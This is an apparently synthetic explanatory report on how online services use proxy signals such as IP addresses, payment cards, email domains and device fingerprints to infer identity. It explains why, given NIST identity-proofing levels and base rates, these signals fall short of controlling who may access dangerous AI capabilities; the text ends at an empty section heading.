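# Proxy signals for user identity and their limits in controlling access to sensitive capabilities

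## What proxy signals are and what an access decision has to establish

A proxy signal is indirect evidence about the user of an online service, such as an IP address, a payment card, an email domain or a device fingerprint (a set of hardware and software characteristics by which a site recognises a device). Providers seldom know who their users are, so they use proxy signals to infer things like which country a customer is probably in, whether a new account resembles one they have closed, and whether a payment will go through. This works well for many commercial purposes. The task is harder when a provider wants to keep particular people from using a capability that could do serious harm if misused, such as an AI model that can find and exploit flaws in software.

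Opening an account with a hosted software service can take five minutes. By the end, the provider has logged the network address the requests came from, a bank has approved a small charge to a card, someone has opened an email and clicked the link in it, and the sign-up page has read the browser's version, language, time zone and screen size.

None of these signals establishes who the user is. The IP address belongs to a connection, which a household or a university may share. The card belongs to a bank account, and the provider has seen its number but not its owner. Anyone with the password can read the mailbox, and someone else may use the same browser tomorrow. The name on the form is weaker evidence still, because the user simply typed it. If the signals agree, as when the card, IP address and browser language are all Dutch, an innocent explanation is more likely. But the agreement is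 between facts about equipment and accounts, and how useful it is depends on what the provider is trying to find out.

### Three questions

A provider may want to know at least three things about a new account:

- Is this account likely to cost us money?
- Who is the person?
- May that person do this?

The first question is about averages. A provider with a hundred thousand accounts wants to keep its losses below some rate, and it can do that without learning anyone's name. A mistake about one account costs a refund or a lost sale. The provider also learns of many of its mistakes, because banks reverse fraudulent payments, and it can adjust.

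The second question has a right answer for each individual, which an average does not provide. The third concerns a person, an act and a rule, so nobody can answer it from facts about the person alone. Providers also get much poorer feedback on the third question, because a provider that lets the wrong person use a dangerous capability may never find out.

The answers can conflict. On the first question, a foreign intelligence officer who uses a valid card and pays every invoice on time counts as an excellent customer.

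### Identity proofing, authentication and authorisation

Much of the vocabulary for distinguishing these questions comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its *Digital Identity Guidelines* (SP 800-63-4, 2025) set requirements for federal agencies, and private firms may adopt them.

*Identity proofing* means establishing that a claimed real-world identity exists and belongs to the applicant, usually with official documents. The *Digital Identity Guidelines* volume on identity proofing (Temoshok, Abruzzi and colleagues, 2025) divides it into three steps. The checker first collects enough information to single out one individual (resolution), then confirms that the documents are genuine and the details accurate (validation), and finally confirms that the applicant is the person the documents were issued to (verification). A thief who presents a genuine passport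 should pass validation but fail verification. The volume rules out quiz questions about the applicant's past for verification, but lets checkers use them as an extra precaution against fraud.

*Authentication* shows that whoever signs in now controls the same credential as before. In NIST's *Digital Identity Model*, a successful authentication demonstrates possession and control of an authenticator, such as a password or security key, that belongs to the account. Without identity proofing, authentication does not establish who the user is.

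*Authorisation* is the decision that an identified party may do a particular thing. The relying party makes this decision. This is NIST's term for the organisation that offers the service and relies on the identity check, which another firm may have carried out. Temoshok and colleagues expressly exclude decisions about a person's suitability or entitlement from the scope of their volume.

A service can perform identity proofing, authentication or authorisation without the other two. A weather site that asks for a password so that it can remember a reader's home town authenticates the reader, but it does not check the reader's name, and it has nothing to authorise because every page is open to everyone. A firm that examines passports for other companies may do only identity proofing. It compares the photograph with the applicant's face and sends its finding to the client, which handles the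 account and makes the decision. A city's payment page may authorise anyone who types in the number of a parking fine to pay that fine, without a passport or password, although the city can identify the payer only as the holder of the number. NIST gives a similar example, guest payment without a lasting account, where the need for proofing and authentication may be lower than the sensitivity of the payment system would suggest.

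Strength in one of these does not imply strength in another. NIST grades authentication on a separate scale, and the top level requires a cryptographic key that the user cannot export from the device that stores it. A user could meet that requirement on an account under an invented name. The provider would then be very confident that the same key had been used again, but would not know whose key it was.

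Even good identity proofing at enrolment covers only the *account holder*, the person in whose name the account is registered. The *actual user*, the person or program using the account, may be someone else. If the account holder lends or sells her credentials, later sign-ins can still succeed even though nobody has checked the new user. NIST makes subscribers responsible for keeping control of their authenticators, which gives the provider grounds to complain about a handover but does not help the provider detect it.

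### Where proxy signals stand on the NIST scale

NIST grades identity proofing in three identity assurance levels, or IALs. At IAL1, the checker collects one acceptable piece of evidence and a government identifier such as a passport number, compares the details with an authoritative or credible source, and takes a step to link them to the applicant. IAL2 requires more or stronger evidence, for example a driving licence together with a validated bank account, and a more rigorous check that the applicant owns it. IAL3 adds an on-site session with a trained agent, who also collects at least one biometric, such as a facial image or fingerprint. By default, NIST assigns IAL1 to services where a proofing failure would have a low impact, IAL2 where the impact would be moderate, and IAL3 where it would be high. An account that the provider knows only by proxy signals falls below all three, in the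 "no identity proofing" category, which requires no link between the applicant and a specific real person.

In the 2017 edition, IAL1 was the label for accounts with self-asserted details. NIST has since redefined it as a modest level of identity proofing, so an account described as IAL1 in an older document may not qualify for any level under the new scale.

A successful charge to a payment card number does not meet the conditions for identity evidence set by Temoshok and colleagues, even though the bank that issued the card probably checked its customer's identity. They accept financial and phone accounts as "fair" evidence, the weakest of their three grades, but only if the checker validates the account with its issuer or another suitable source and the applicant demonstrates control of it, for instance by reporting the value of a tiny test payment or by logging in at the bank. A charge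 meets neither condition, and even with a fully validated bank account, the checker would still need a government identifier.

The standard uses proxy signals as fraud checks during identity proofing, to catch impostors and bulk attacks, but not as a replacement for evidence of who the applicant is. Temoshok and colleagues require firms that proof people remotely to look for high-risk indicators such as blocklisted IP addresses. They recommend device fingerprinting to counter automated attacks and duplicate enrolments, and checking how long a phone or email account has existed. A firm may use fraud measures to compensate for a requirement it does not meet, but it must then document the deviation and tell the organisations that rely on it.

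This scale is only a rough guide to controlling access to AI capabilities. NIST wrote the guidelines for natural persons, excluded national security systems, and did not explicitly address access through application programming interfaces, which let software call an AI model directly. The guidelines therefore do not directly give the right level for a dangerous AI capability. The default mapping would assign IAL3 to a capability whose misuse could have catastrophic effects, but it is hard to imagine a mass-market service requiring every customer to appear before an agent. For such conflicts, NIST suggests partitioning the service so that less sensitive functions remain available at a lower level of assurance.

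A provider can also make the reverse error of treating an account as defective merely because it rests on proxy signals. NIST does not require identity proofing when a service needs no personal information to carry out its transactions, and it accepts anonymous or pseudonymous accounts wherever access does not depend on confidence in a person's real-life identity. Such an account becomes defective when the provider uses it to make a decision that does depend on who the person is.

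### Strategic access control

*Strategic access control* means limiting a capability to permitted people because its misuse could harm national security or public safety, rather than the provider's revenue. A provider that practises it is asking the third question. The answer may depend on the user's nationality (as with the June 2026 order on foreign nationals), employer, professional role or purpose, or on who owns the employer. Some proxy signal or sign-up detail seems to approximate each of these.

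| Attribute | Nearest available indication | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Nationality | Country of the IP address or card | Foreign nationals live, connect and bank in every country |
| Employer | Domain of the email address | Contractors, former staff or a thief may have the mailbox |
| Ownership of the employer | Company's billing address | The owners may sit in another country, behind other companies |
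| Professional role | Job title on the sign-up form | The user wrote it |
| Purpose | First requests to the service | A defender and an attacker may ask for the same thing |

Some of the attributes in the table are easier to verify than others. A provider can ask an employer to confirm that somebody works there, and a passport is good evidence of the nationality it records, though it does not exclude a second one. Purpose is harder to verify, because it concerns what the user will do later and no authority issues a document about that. Identity proofing would therefore help with some attributes and do little for others. This matters because some AI companies now check identity documents before they open sensitive capabilities.

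### Knowing who someone is and deciding what they may do

Kurz (2026), in *Multi-Jurisdictional Legal Identity Assurance for Capability Gating*, argues that how strongly someone is identified and what they are permitted to do are separate matters. He imagines a society in which nobody lies. When a traveller states her name at the border, the officials believe her without a passport. They may still refuse her entry, because knowing who she is does not settle whether to admit her.

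In the real world, Kurz proposes, the assurance that an act demands depends on two quantities:

*A* ≈ *f*(*δ* · *κ*)

Here *A* is the assurance demanded, *δ* is the act's exposure to deception and *κ* is the weight of its consequences. With no deception, the only requirement is an identifier that tells one person from another. When anyone may be lying and much is at stake, the assurance demanded rises towards the strongest verification available. Kurz does not specify *f* or give units for *δ* and *κ*, so nobody can calculate a threshold from the formula. It is best read as showing only the direction in which *A* changes with *δ* and *κ*.

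His second formula is more useful for judging proxy signals. For an act *a*, the demand is a set of pairs:

*D*(*a*) = {(*r*, *s*<sub>min</sub>(*a*, *r*)) : *r* ∈ *R*(*a*)}

*R*(*a*) is the set of kinds of fact that the act requires, and *s*<sub>min</sub> is the minimum strength of confirmation for each of them. An age-restricted purchase requires only a date of birth. A restricted AI model might require a nationality and an employer, each with strong confirmation. A provider can fail to meet these requirements because the right fact is too weakly confirmed or because it has the wrong kind of fact. Better technology may solve the first problem, but not the second. For the AI model, location is not in *R*(*a*), and a provider that could locate every connection to the exact building without error would still not know anyone's nationality.

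Kurz also separates facts from the legal tests that people apply to them. Citizenship, residence and authority to act for a company are facts, each valid for a certain period. Whether they make someone eligible depends on the law that governs the act at the time, so the same fact may satisfy one rule and fail another. A user can lose permission even though nothing about her has changed, for example when a legislature amends the rule or a foreign buyer acquires her employer. Kurz adds that a provider can have no more assurance about a company than about the people through whom it acts. If two people must sign together, the provider's assurance about the company can be no higher than its assurance about the less well identified signer.

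The paper proposes a design that has not been tested on real users, so its claims for the system as a whole deserve some caution. The separation between identifying someone and granting them access needs no such test, because it is common for well-identified people to be refused and for unidentified people to be admitted.

A provider cannot apply a rule about nationality until somebody has established the applicant's nationality, so identification is necessary for applying such a rule, but it is not sufficient for deciding access. Suppose a security researcher asks for access to a model that finds software flaws, and an agent inspects her passport in person, to the standard of IAL3. The provider now knows who she is, but not who owns the firm she works for or what she intends to do with the flaws, and the access rule may depend on either.

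Kurz also objects to demanding maximum verification, including documents, from everyone before granting access, because it gathers data that most acts do not need, excludes people who cannot produce the documents, and subjects every user to the precautions that the rarest case requires.

The evidence below starts with how services turn signals into decisions and what an indirect signal can prove in theory. It then covers measurement studies, commercial and regulatory records, and studies of markets and natural experiments. It ends with reports from AI providers and investigators, a legal case about nationality and ownership, and programmes that check identity documents.

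## How services collect the signals and turn them into a risk score

An online service has to look up the raw signals in databases or ask a bank before it can describe a user as "a French customer on a home connection", and each lookup adds an assumption.

### IP addresses

A server needs an address to reply to, so it always receives one. If the traffic passes through a relay (a server or service that forwards traffic so that it seems to come from elsewhere), the server receives the relay's address instead of the user's.

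Five regional registries allocate IP addresses in blocks to internet providers, companies and universities, and they publish who holds each block. A service can therefore look up the name of the organisation that holds an IP address, often a telecoms company, and its registered address. But *IPGeoAI* (2026) points out that the registered address often differs from the network's physical location. For example, a carrier can register a block at its head office and use it for customers at the other end of the country.

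Firms that sell location databases therefore add other evidence. *IPGeoAI* lists feeds from partners, submissions from users and data mining, and *Geofeed Adoption and Authentication* (2025) adds machine learning, clicks on search results and measurements of delay. Delay limits how far away a machine can be, because light travels through optical fibre at roughly 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the machine that replied is at most 1,000 kilometres away, and measurements from several known points narrow the area further. However, that machine may be a relay. Database records also become outdated when an internet provider moves a block of addresses elsewhere.

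Since 2020, network operators have been able to publish the locations of their own addresses in a *geofeed*, a plain text file in which each line gives a block of addresses with a country, region and city. Database firms download these files. *Geoflaw* (Gasser and Beverly, 2026) found more than 5,000 of them in November 2026, covering 1.6 million blocks. Each week, 12–20% of the published links did not work, and about one file in five broke the format rules. Only about 3,800 blocks had substantively different locations in different files. For example, one file placed a block of 256 addresses in Sydney and another placed it in Singapore.

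Operators declare these locations themselves, which matters more here than the errors. The standard lets operators sign a geofeed cryptographically, but Gasser and Beverly found no signed files. A signature would prove only that the holder of the address block wrote the file, not that the locations in it are correct.

Services also want to know what kind of network an address belongs to. Registries do not record whether a block serves homes or servers, so database firms work it out from several clues:

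- The holder's line of business often settles the matter, as with a hosting company.
- Large cloud companies publish lists of their own address ranges.
- Operators give many addresses a technical name, and an abbreviation such as "dsl" in it points to home subscribers.
- Mobile carriers tend to put many subscribers behind one address, so a large number of unrelated phones appear there at once.
- A block registered to a manufacturer or a bank probably serves its offices.

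People seldom browse the web from a data centre, so a data-centre IP address suggests a relay or an automated program. But an employee can also appear to have one if their company sends all staff traffic through a security gateway. A home IP address is weaker evidence of an ordinary user than it seems, because a machine in a home can forward traffic for someone else.

At best, an IP lookup can show, for example, that the last machine to forward a request is on a network that its operator seems to use for home subscribers in France. It does not identify who sent the request or show whether that person is in France.

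### Cards and billing

The first digits of a card number, called the bank identification number (BIN), identify the bank that issued the card. Visa's *Eight-digit BIN Industry Change* describes the move from six digits to eight as the supply of six-digit numbers ran down. According to Mastercard's *API Data Elements*, a merchant who looks up a BIN gets the issuer's name, the country for which the BIN range is licensed, whether the card is credit, debit or prepaid, and whether the bank sells it to consumers or companies.

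One field that concerns identity directly is Mastercard's flag for ranges of anonymous prepaid cards, which issuers provide with little or no identity check. The opposite value, "N", covers both prepaid cards whose issuers do check identity and all cards that are not prepaid. It doesn't indicate how well a particular bank checked a particular customer.

The merchant can next send the bank the billing address that the customer typed, and the bank compares it with its records. Chase's *AVS and card verification codes* sorts the answers into full match, partial match, no match and unavailable, and advises merchants to treat "unavailable" as "unknown" and rely on other signals. The same response code can mean different things on different cards. In Chase's table, Y means that both street and postcode match on a Visa card, but that only the street matches on a Discover card. A customer who writes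 "St." for "Street" may get a partial match. Many banks do not take part in the scheme, in which case Mastercard's *Address Verification Service* ignores the address.

The strongest card check is *3-D Secure*, in which the issuing bank itself authenticates the cardholder during an online payment. EMVCo, the card networks' joint standards body, publishes the specification. In a browser, it usually goes like this:

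1. The merchant's page loads an invisible frame from the bank's side, and a script in the frame reads the browser's characteristics. It has about five seconds.
2. The merchant sends the bank an authentication request with the IP address, browser version, language, time zone, screen size, billing address, email address and other details. The specification defines over a hundred data elements.
3. The bank assesses the risk in real time. As EMVCo explains, it also considers the cardholder's past transactions and relationship with the merchant.
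4. The bank approves the request silently, demands more proof or declines. Visa describes these as the outcomes for low, moderate and high risk.

When the bank asks for more proof, the cardholder may have to enter a one-time passcode from her phone or confirm the payment in her banking app, according to EMVCo's *Optimising Online Payment Authentication with EMV 3-D Secure*. EMVCo calls this the *challenge flow*, and calls authentication that requires no action from her the *frictionless flow*.

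A merchant may not notice whether the bank challenged the cardholder or authenticated them from risk signals alone. Stripe's *Supported attributes*, which lists the data that the payment processor Stripe offers merchants for writing fraud rules, has a single true-or-false field for successful 3-D Secure authentication and notes that this can be "either risk-based or challenge-based". In the risk-based case, the cardholder does nothing. The bank looks at an IP address, a browser and a payment history, so the authentication is itself an inference from proxy signals. Some of those signals also feed into the merchant's own score, so a merchant that treats the bank's approval and an ordinary-looking IP address as independent evidence counts some of the evidence twice.

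EMVCo also allows *delegated authentication*, in which the bank lets the merchant authenticate the cardholder and report the result. The bank then considers that report and normally confirms it.

Each of these checks supports a fairly narrow conclusion:

| Result | What the provider may conclude |
|---|---|
| BIN lookup returns "France, consumer, debit" | The card comes from a range with a French licence that the bank sells to consumers |
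| The bank approves a charge | The issuing bank accepted this card for this amount at that moment |
| The address matches | The customer typed the address that the bank has on file |
| The security code matches | Whoever entered the details knew the code printed on the card |
| 3-D Secure succeeds silently | The bank's own risk assessment found little cause for concern |
| 3-D Secure succeeds after a challenge | Someone with access to the cardholder's phone or banking app confirmed the payment |

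None of these signals establishes that the person lives in France. A corporate card does not even establish that the person typing works for the company, unless the bank's challenge reached the right employee.

Merchants have a financial reason to use 3-D Secure because, as Chase notes, it shifts liability for disputed payments away from them. This helps them avoid paying for fraud even when nobody identifies the fraudster.

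### Email addresses

When someone uses a one-time link or code that a service sent to an email address, the service learns only that this person could read the mailbox at that time. The user may have created the mailbox a minute earlier.

Services also compare the address's domain, the part after the @ sign, with lists of free mail providers. An address at a free provider shows almost nothing about affiliation, since anyone can open one. An address at an organisation's own domain shows that whoever runs the organisation's mail created a mailbox or forwards messages to one. The user may not be an employee, since contractors and former staff may have mailboxes too.

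Services get a domain's age from public registration records, which usually include the creation date. Fraud scoring counts a new domain against an applicant because people who expect to lose their accounts have little reason to keep a domain for years. But founders of new companies also have new domains. The creation date shows only when the name was registered, and an old domain can have a new owner.

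A stronger check tests whether the customer controls the whole domain. The service gives the customer a random string to publish in the domain's technical records, which only someone with administrator access can edit. If the string appears there, the service knows that the customer has that access. It must still confirm that the company owns the domain, and to identify a person, it must ask the company. Domain control is therefore more useful for admitting an organisation than for judging the people inside it.

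### Device fingerprints

*Mitigating Browser Fingerprinting in Web Specifications* (Doty and Ritter, 2025) distinguishes two ways of collecting the data for a device fingerprint. Doty and Ritter wrote it for the Privacy Working Group of the World Wide Web Consortium, which sets web standards, to advise on making fingerprinting harder.

Passive fingerprinting uses what every web request contains, such as the IP address and a line of text that names the browser and operating system. Active fingerprinting runs code in the browser. *How Unique is Whose Web Browser?* (2024) reports that FingerprintJS, a common open-source script, collects the time zone, screen resolution, colour depth, platform, number of touch points, fonts, plug-ins and storage settings. The study also collected the name of the graphics hardware and two *canvas* images. To make a canvas image, a script has the browser draw shapes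 or text and reads back the pixels, which differ slightly between machines because fonts and graphics hardware differ.

How far a property narrows things down depends on how rare its value is. The usual measure is the number of bits:

*I* = −log<sub>2</sub> *p*

Here *p* is the share of browsers with that value. A time zone shared by one visitor in sixteen provides 4 bits, and a set of fonts shared by one in a thousand provides about 10. Doty and Ritter note that "30-some bits" would be enough to identify every person on Earth individually, since 2<sup>33</sup> is about 8.6 billion. The bits add up only if the properties are independent, which they often are not. Someone who knows that a browser runs on a particular tablet can already guess its screen size, so the screen size adds almost no information.

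To turn the values into an identifier, a script can join them into one long string and apply a hash function, which produces a short code. The same values always give the same code, but changing one value gives an entirely different code, so hashed fingerprints are fragile. *CPU-Auth* (2026) reports that installing one additional font changed the FingerprintJS fingerprint in its tests. A service that wants to recognise returning devices can instead store the values separately and accept a close match, but it will sometimes confuse two similar machines.

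A device can also have more than one fingerprint. The Secure Technology Alliance (2024), an industry association, notes that two merchants with different software suppliers may get different identifiers for the same device, and that a browser produces a different identifier from an app. Browser makers are also reducing the data available for fingerprinting. According to Mozilla's *Firefox expands fingerprint protections* (2025), Firefox 145 limits what sites can learn about details such as processor cores and touch points, which cut the share of users who look unique by almost half. Mozilla introduced the new limits first in private browsing and the strict protection mode. It still lets sites read the user's actual time zone because calendars and conferencing tools need it.

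A matching fingerprint is therefore evidence that a browser with very similar settings has visited before. Employers often issue identical laptops, so the earlier visitor may be a colleague. A mismatch is even weaker evidence, as the font test shows. Fingerprints can still be good enough for account security. *SoK* (2025), a survey of web tracking, describes how a service can ask for a one-time password when a login comes from a very different browser than usual. This delays the rightful user by a few seconds but stops a thief who has only the password.

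### Linking accounts

Signals become more informative when a service compares accounts. Forty accounts opened in one afternoon, each with a different name and email address, may all look ordinary individually. But if thirty-eight of them used the same device, the service has good reason to look closer.

The standard way to represent this is a graph with accounts on one side and devices, cards or addresses on the other. A line joins an account to each item it has used. *Heterogeneous Graph Neural Networks for Malicious Account Detection* (2020) starts from a simple measure of how closely two accounts are connected:

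*a*<sub>*ij*</sub> = **x**<sub>*i*</sub> · **x**<sub>*j*</sub>

In the simplest version, **x**<sub>*i*</sub> is a list with a 1 for every device account *i* has used and a 0 for every other device, so the product counts the devices the two accounts have in common. The researchers plotted seven days of sign-ups and logins and found two patterns that their model learns from. Malicious accounts concentrated on particular devices and tended to be active in short bursts, while normal accounts were spread evenly over devices and stayed active in the days after registration.

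Payment processors offer merchants a simpler version of this. Stripe tells merchants how many cards have appeared with a given email address, IP address or billing address in the past hour, day or week, or since 2020. It also assigns each card number a fixed code, so a merchant can recognise the same card on two accounts without storing the number.

Services may also link accounts indirectly. If account A shares a card with B, and B shares a device with C, a service may treat all three as one operation, even though A and C have nothing directly in common. This can group hundreds of strangers together because they used the same busy café or university network. Services can guard against this by giving less weight to items that many people share. A shared card is strong evidence of a connection because few people lend theirs out, whereas an IP address used by five thousand subscribers is very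 weak evidence.

Even a strong link shows only that two accounts used the same thing, such as a payment card, which spouses can share. Links can also fail to reveal who is using an account. If a reseller sells others the use of accounts he controls, the accounts may link to one another and to him, but his customers, who are the actual users, don't appear in the graph. Social networks can also use links between friends as evidence, which *Graph-based Fake Account Detection* (Safarpoor Dehkordi and Zehmakan, 2025) surveys, but most customers of a cloud or AI service have no such links to one another.

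### From signals to a decision

A risk score is a number computed from many signals that estimates how likely an account or transaction is to be abusive. One of the simplest models, logistic regression, gives each signal a weight and adds the weights up:

*z* = *b* + *w*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub>*x*<sub>2</sub> + … + *w*<sub>*n*</sub>*x*<sub>*n*</sub>

*p* = 1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−*z*</sup>)

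Each *x* is a signal, for instance 1 if the address belongs to a data centre and 0 if it does not. Each *w* is that signal's weight, the constant *b* reflects how common abuse is before any signal is considered, and *p* is the estimated probability of abuse. Commercial systems use more complicated models that can handle combinations, such as a new domain that matters only when the card is prepaid. Like logistic regression, these models need past cases with known outcomes, which developers use to fit the weights. Those outcomes determine what the score measures. If they are disputed payments, the model estimates the risk of a disputed payment, not of other kinds of abuse.

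A provider then sets thresholds. Suppose an honest customer brings in a profit *m* and an abusive one causes a loss *ℓ*. Accepting an applicant pays off on average as long as (1 − *p*)*m* is greater than *pℓ*, so the provider should refuse when

*p* > *m* / (*m* + *ℓ*)

With a profit of $20 and a loss of $80, the threshold is 20%. When a request is neither clearly acceptable nor clearly refusable, the provider can use a *step-up check*, a stronger check required only when the score or the requested capability warrants it. The check is worth running when its result could change the decision. The formula suits card fraud because merchants know roughly what a disputed payment costs them. Nobody has a comparable record for estimating the loss, *ℓ*, from misuse of a dangerous capability.

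Stripe, for example, says its fraud system scores payments from 0 to 100 and by default treats a score of 65 or more as "elevated" risk and 75 or more as "highest". In Stripe's *Fraud prevention rules*, elevated-risk payments go to review and highest-risk payments are blocked. In an example from Stripe's *Transaction risk prevention*, a payment with a score of 92 never reaches the card network, so the customer's bank cannot assess it. A merchant who knows that the customer is genuine can add her to an allow list, but this does not retry the failed payment.

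The thresholds are business choices. Stripe lets merchants change them and, in *Risk setting and risk controls*, recommends newer controls that use machine learning tailored to each business. The same card can therefore pass at one shop and fail at another, even if neither shop made a mistake.

### A worked sign-up

The following example uses invented but plausible weights. A freelance security researcher in Lyon wants an account with an AI provider. She founded her firm and registered its domain three weeks ago, and a client requires her to send her traffic through a relay in the Netherlands. The provider accepts applicants who score below 20, asks those who score from 20 to 59 for a step-up check, and refuses those who score 60 or above. The score here is *p* as a percentage, though real scores need not be.

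| Signal | Weight | Running total *z* | Score so far |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Starting value (1 abusive account in 100) | −4.6 | −4.6 | 1 |
| IP address in a data centre | +1.6 | −3.0 | 5 |
| IP country differs from card country | +0.7 | −2.3 | 9 |
| Bank does not support address matching | 0.0 | −2.3 | 9 |
| Bank approves silently through 3-D Secure | −0.4 | −2.7 | 6 |
| Email at an organisation's domain | −0.5 | −3.2 | 4 |
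| Domain is three weeks old | +1.3 | −1.9 | 13 |
| Two other accounts this week with the same device fingerprint | +1.5 | −0.4 | 40 |

Her score of 40 triggers a step-up check. The provider asks her bank for a full 3-D Secure challenge, and she confirms the payment in her banking app. The weight for the bank's authentication changes from −0.4 to −1.8, which lowers *z* to −1.8 and the score to 14, so the provider opens the account.

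Without the device link, she would have scored 13 and passed straight through. The two other accounts may be her own abandoned attempts from the same morning, but the provider cannot tell them apart from accounts that an operation has opened in bulk.

The relay also counts against her twice, once for the data centre and once for the Dutch address. If the model counted only the data centre, her score before the step-up check would have been 25. Fitting all the weights together reduces this kind of double counting, which an analyst who sets weights by hand can easily overlook.

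Her score of 14 estimates the chance that her account will turn out like the abusive accounts in the training data. A provider that has never identified a foreign intelligence customer has no such account to train on. The calculation doesn't include her nationality or what she intends to do with the model. The French card affected the score only because it did not match the Dutch address, and a Dutch card would have lowered it.

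### What AI platforms record

AI providers collect these signals at sign-up and then add their own records. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) presents a taxonomy of twenty ways to govern AI during *inference*, when a trained model answers requests. For the taxonomy, Ansari examined four providers' documentation as it stood on 22 May 2026.

| Provider | Accounts and access | Records and retention |
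|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Users, projects and access keys; usage tiers; list of supported countries | Abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default; options that exclude customer content or retain no data |
| Anthropic | Spending and usage tiers; identity documents or biometric data in defined circumstances | Token counts for every request |
| Google Vertex AI | Permissions for each project and resource; a consent step for some advanced models | Audit logs; abuse monitoring with a 90-day standard tier and a 60-day tier for designated models |
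| AWS Bedrock | Permissions for each account and role | Audit logs through a separate AWS service |

Providers bill by counting tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes. With these records, a provider can trace a request to an account and an access key, see how much the account uses, and cut off its access. Ansari describes this as authenticated account identity and request tracing, and expressly not as full know-your-customer (KYC) checking, which banks use to identify customers and assess their risk.

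Some entries in the table are weaker evidence of identity than they appear. OpenAI unlocks its paid tiers once a customer has paid $5, $50, $100, $250 or $1,000, so a high tier shows only that somebody has paid a certain amount. Region records show where in its own infrastructure a provider admitted and routed a request. A request processed in the United States may have come from anywhere the service accepts traffic.

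Programmatic access weakens several signals further. A person who signs up in a browser leaves a device fingerprint, but a program that calls the model with an access key has no screen or fonts to read. Most such programs run on servers, so a data-centre address, which would be suspicious at sign-up, is normal. If a customer has built a product on the model, the AI provider sees the customer's address and key, but can't see the people using the product unless the customer passes on information about them. Large OpenAI customers can restrict access to listed IP addresses or require their machines to present a cryptographic certificate. These measures protect customers against stolen keys, but they only confirm that requests come from machines the customer chose.

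Ansari rates identity and request tracing as "currently deployable" because the technology is in commercial use. He also assessed its adequacy against twelve combinations of an adversary's role and capability, six of which did not apply to this mechanism. Of the other six, he judged it adequate against two, partly adequate against two and inadequate against two. He judged none of the twenty mechanisms adequate against a highly capable state that runs the service itself.

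## What theory says an indirect signal can prove

A fraud detector that works well for a payment company can be nearly useless for finding a few forbidden users among millions of customers. The difference comes from the *base rate*, the share of a population that has the property being tested for.

### One detector, two populations

Suppose a detector flags a share *d* of the bad cases and, by mistake, a share *f* of the good ones. If the base rate of bad cases is *b*, then *N* cases include *bN* bad ones, of which the detector flags *dbN*, and (1 − *b*)*N* good ones, of which it flags *f*(1 − *b*)*N*. Dividing the correct flags by all flags gives Bayes' rule for the probability that a flagged case is bad:

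P(bad | flag) = *db* / (*db* + *f*(1 − *b*))

Suppose a detector catches 95% of bad cases and wrongly flags 1% of good ones. A payment company runs it on 10 million payments of $100 each, 0.5% of which are fraudulent. An AI provider runs a detector with the same error rates on 10 million accounts, 100 of which belong to *prohibited users*, people whom its access rule excludes. These figures are invented.

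| | Payments | Accounts |
|---|---:|---:|
| Bad cases | 50,000 | 100 |
| Correct flags | 47,500 | 95 |
| Wrong flags | 99,500 | 99,999 |
| All flags | 147,000 | 100,094 |
| Share of flags that are right | 32% | 0.095% |
| Missed bad cases | 2,500 | 5 |

About one flagged payment in three is fraudulent, so it makes sense to hold flagged payments for review. But reviewers of the flagged accounts would have to check more than a thousand accounts for each prohibited user they found. At ten minutes per account, reviewing all of them would take about 16,700 hours.

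Catching more of the prohibited users would barely help, since even perfect detection would add only five correct flags. For half the flags to be correct, the detector could wrongly flag only about one in 105,000 permitted users, instead of one in 100.

Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, reached a similar figure for software that looks for break-ins on computer networks. He imagined a small office whose machines write a million log records a day, with two intrusions that each leave traces in ten records. Even if the software caught every trace, it would need a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be right. At 1 in 1,000, about 2% would be right, and he expected staff to stop caring about the alarms long before accuracy fell that low. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* points out that ignoring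 the alarms makes the detector useless. Axelsson's intrusion figures were guesses, but several detectors in published tests had false-alarm rates ten to a thousand times higher than his example required.

Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) gives an example with 10 spies among 10,000 government employees, and assumes a lie detector more accurate than the research supports. With the threshold set to catch most of the spies, 1,606 people fail the test, including 8 spies. Moving it to reduce false positives cuts the number who fail to 41, but 8 of the 10 spies then pass. Spies are 1 in 1,000 of the employees in this example, a hundred times the base rate in the account example.

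Test results can hide the problem. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) note in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* that misuse is rare in the real world but common in the benchmarks for studying it. If half the accounts in a test set belonged to prohibited users, 99% of the example detector's flags would be right.

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) proves a formula for converting a probability from one base rate to another. The freelance researcher in Lyon, for instance, had a score of 14% from a model with a base rate of one abusive account in 100. With a base rate of one prohibited user in 100,000, the same evidence would have given a probability of about 1 in 6,000. But the conversion is valid only if bad cases show the same signals in both populations, and intelligence officers may not show the same signals as card thieves.

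### Two kinds of miss

Now suppose the fraudsters and the prohibited users learn what the detector looks for, and the share of them it catches falls from 95% to 20%. Ordinary customers behave as before, so the detector still wrongly flags 1% of them.

Axelsson describes a similar result in tests that Lincoln Labs ran for DARPA, the US defence research agency. Detection rates fell sharply when the systems were tested on unfamiliar attacks, but false alarms did not rise correspondingly. He suspected that the false-alarm figures were misleadingly low, because the testers had varied the attacks but not the innocent traffic.

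In the payment example, missed frauds rise from 2,500 to 40,000 and losses rise from $250,000 to $4 million, which is 0.4% of the company's $1 billion in sales. In the account example, the number of prohibited users who get in rises from 5 to 80. Both increases are sixteenfold, but the company can absorb the fraud losses much more easily.

A missed fraud costs about as much as the payment, so each loss has a limit. The losses are spread over thousands of payments, which makes the total predictable. If the original misses were independent, the $250,000 would seldom vary by more than $10,000 either way. A company can add a cost like that to its prices or insure against it.

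The harm that a prohibited user can do has no such connection to the price of an account, and one success may be enough. If each of *k* admitted users independently has a probability *q* of causing serious harm, the probability that at least one does so is

1 − (1 − *q*)<sup>*k*</sup>

When *q* is 1%, the probability is 63% if the provider admits all 100 prohibited users and 5% if it admits five, so the original detector greatly reduces it. The adaptation raises the number admitted to 80 and the probability to 55%, which removes most of the benefit.

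### Where to set the threshold

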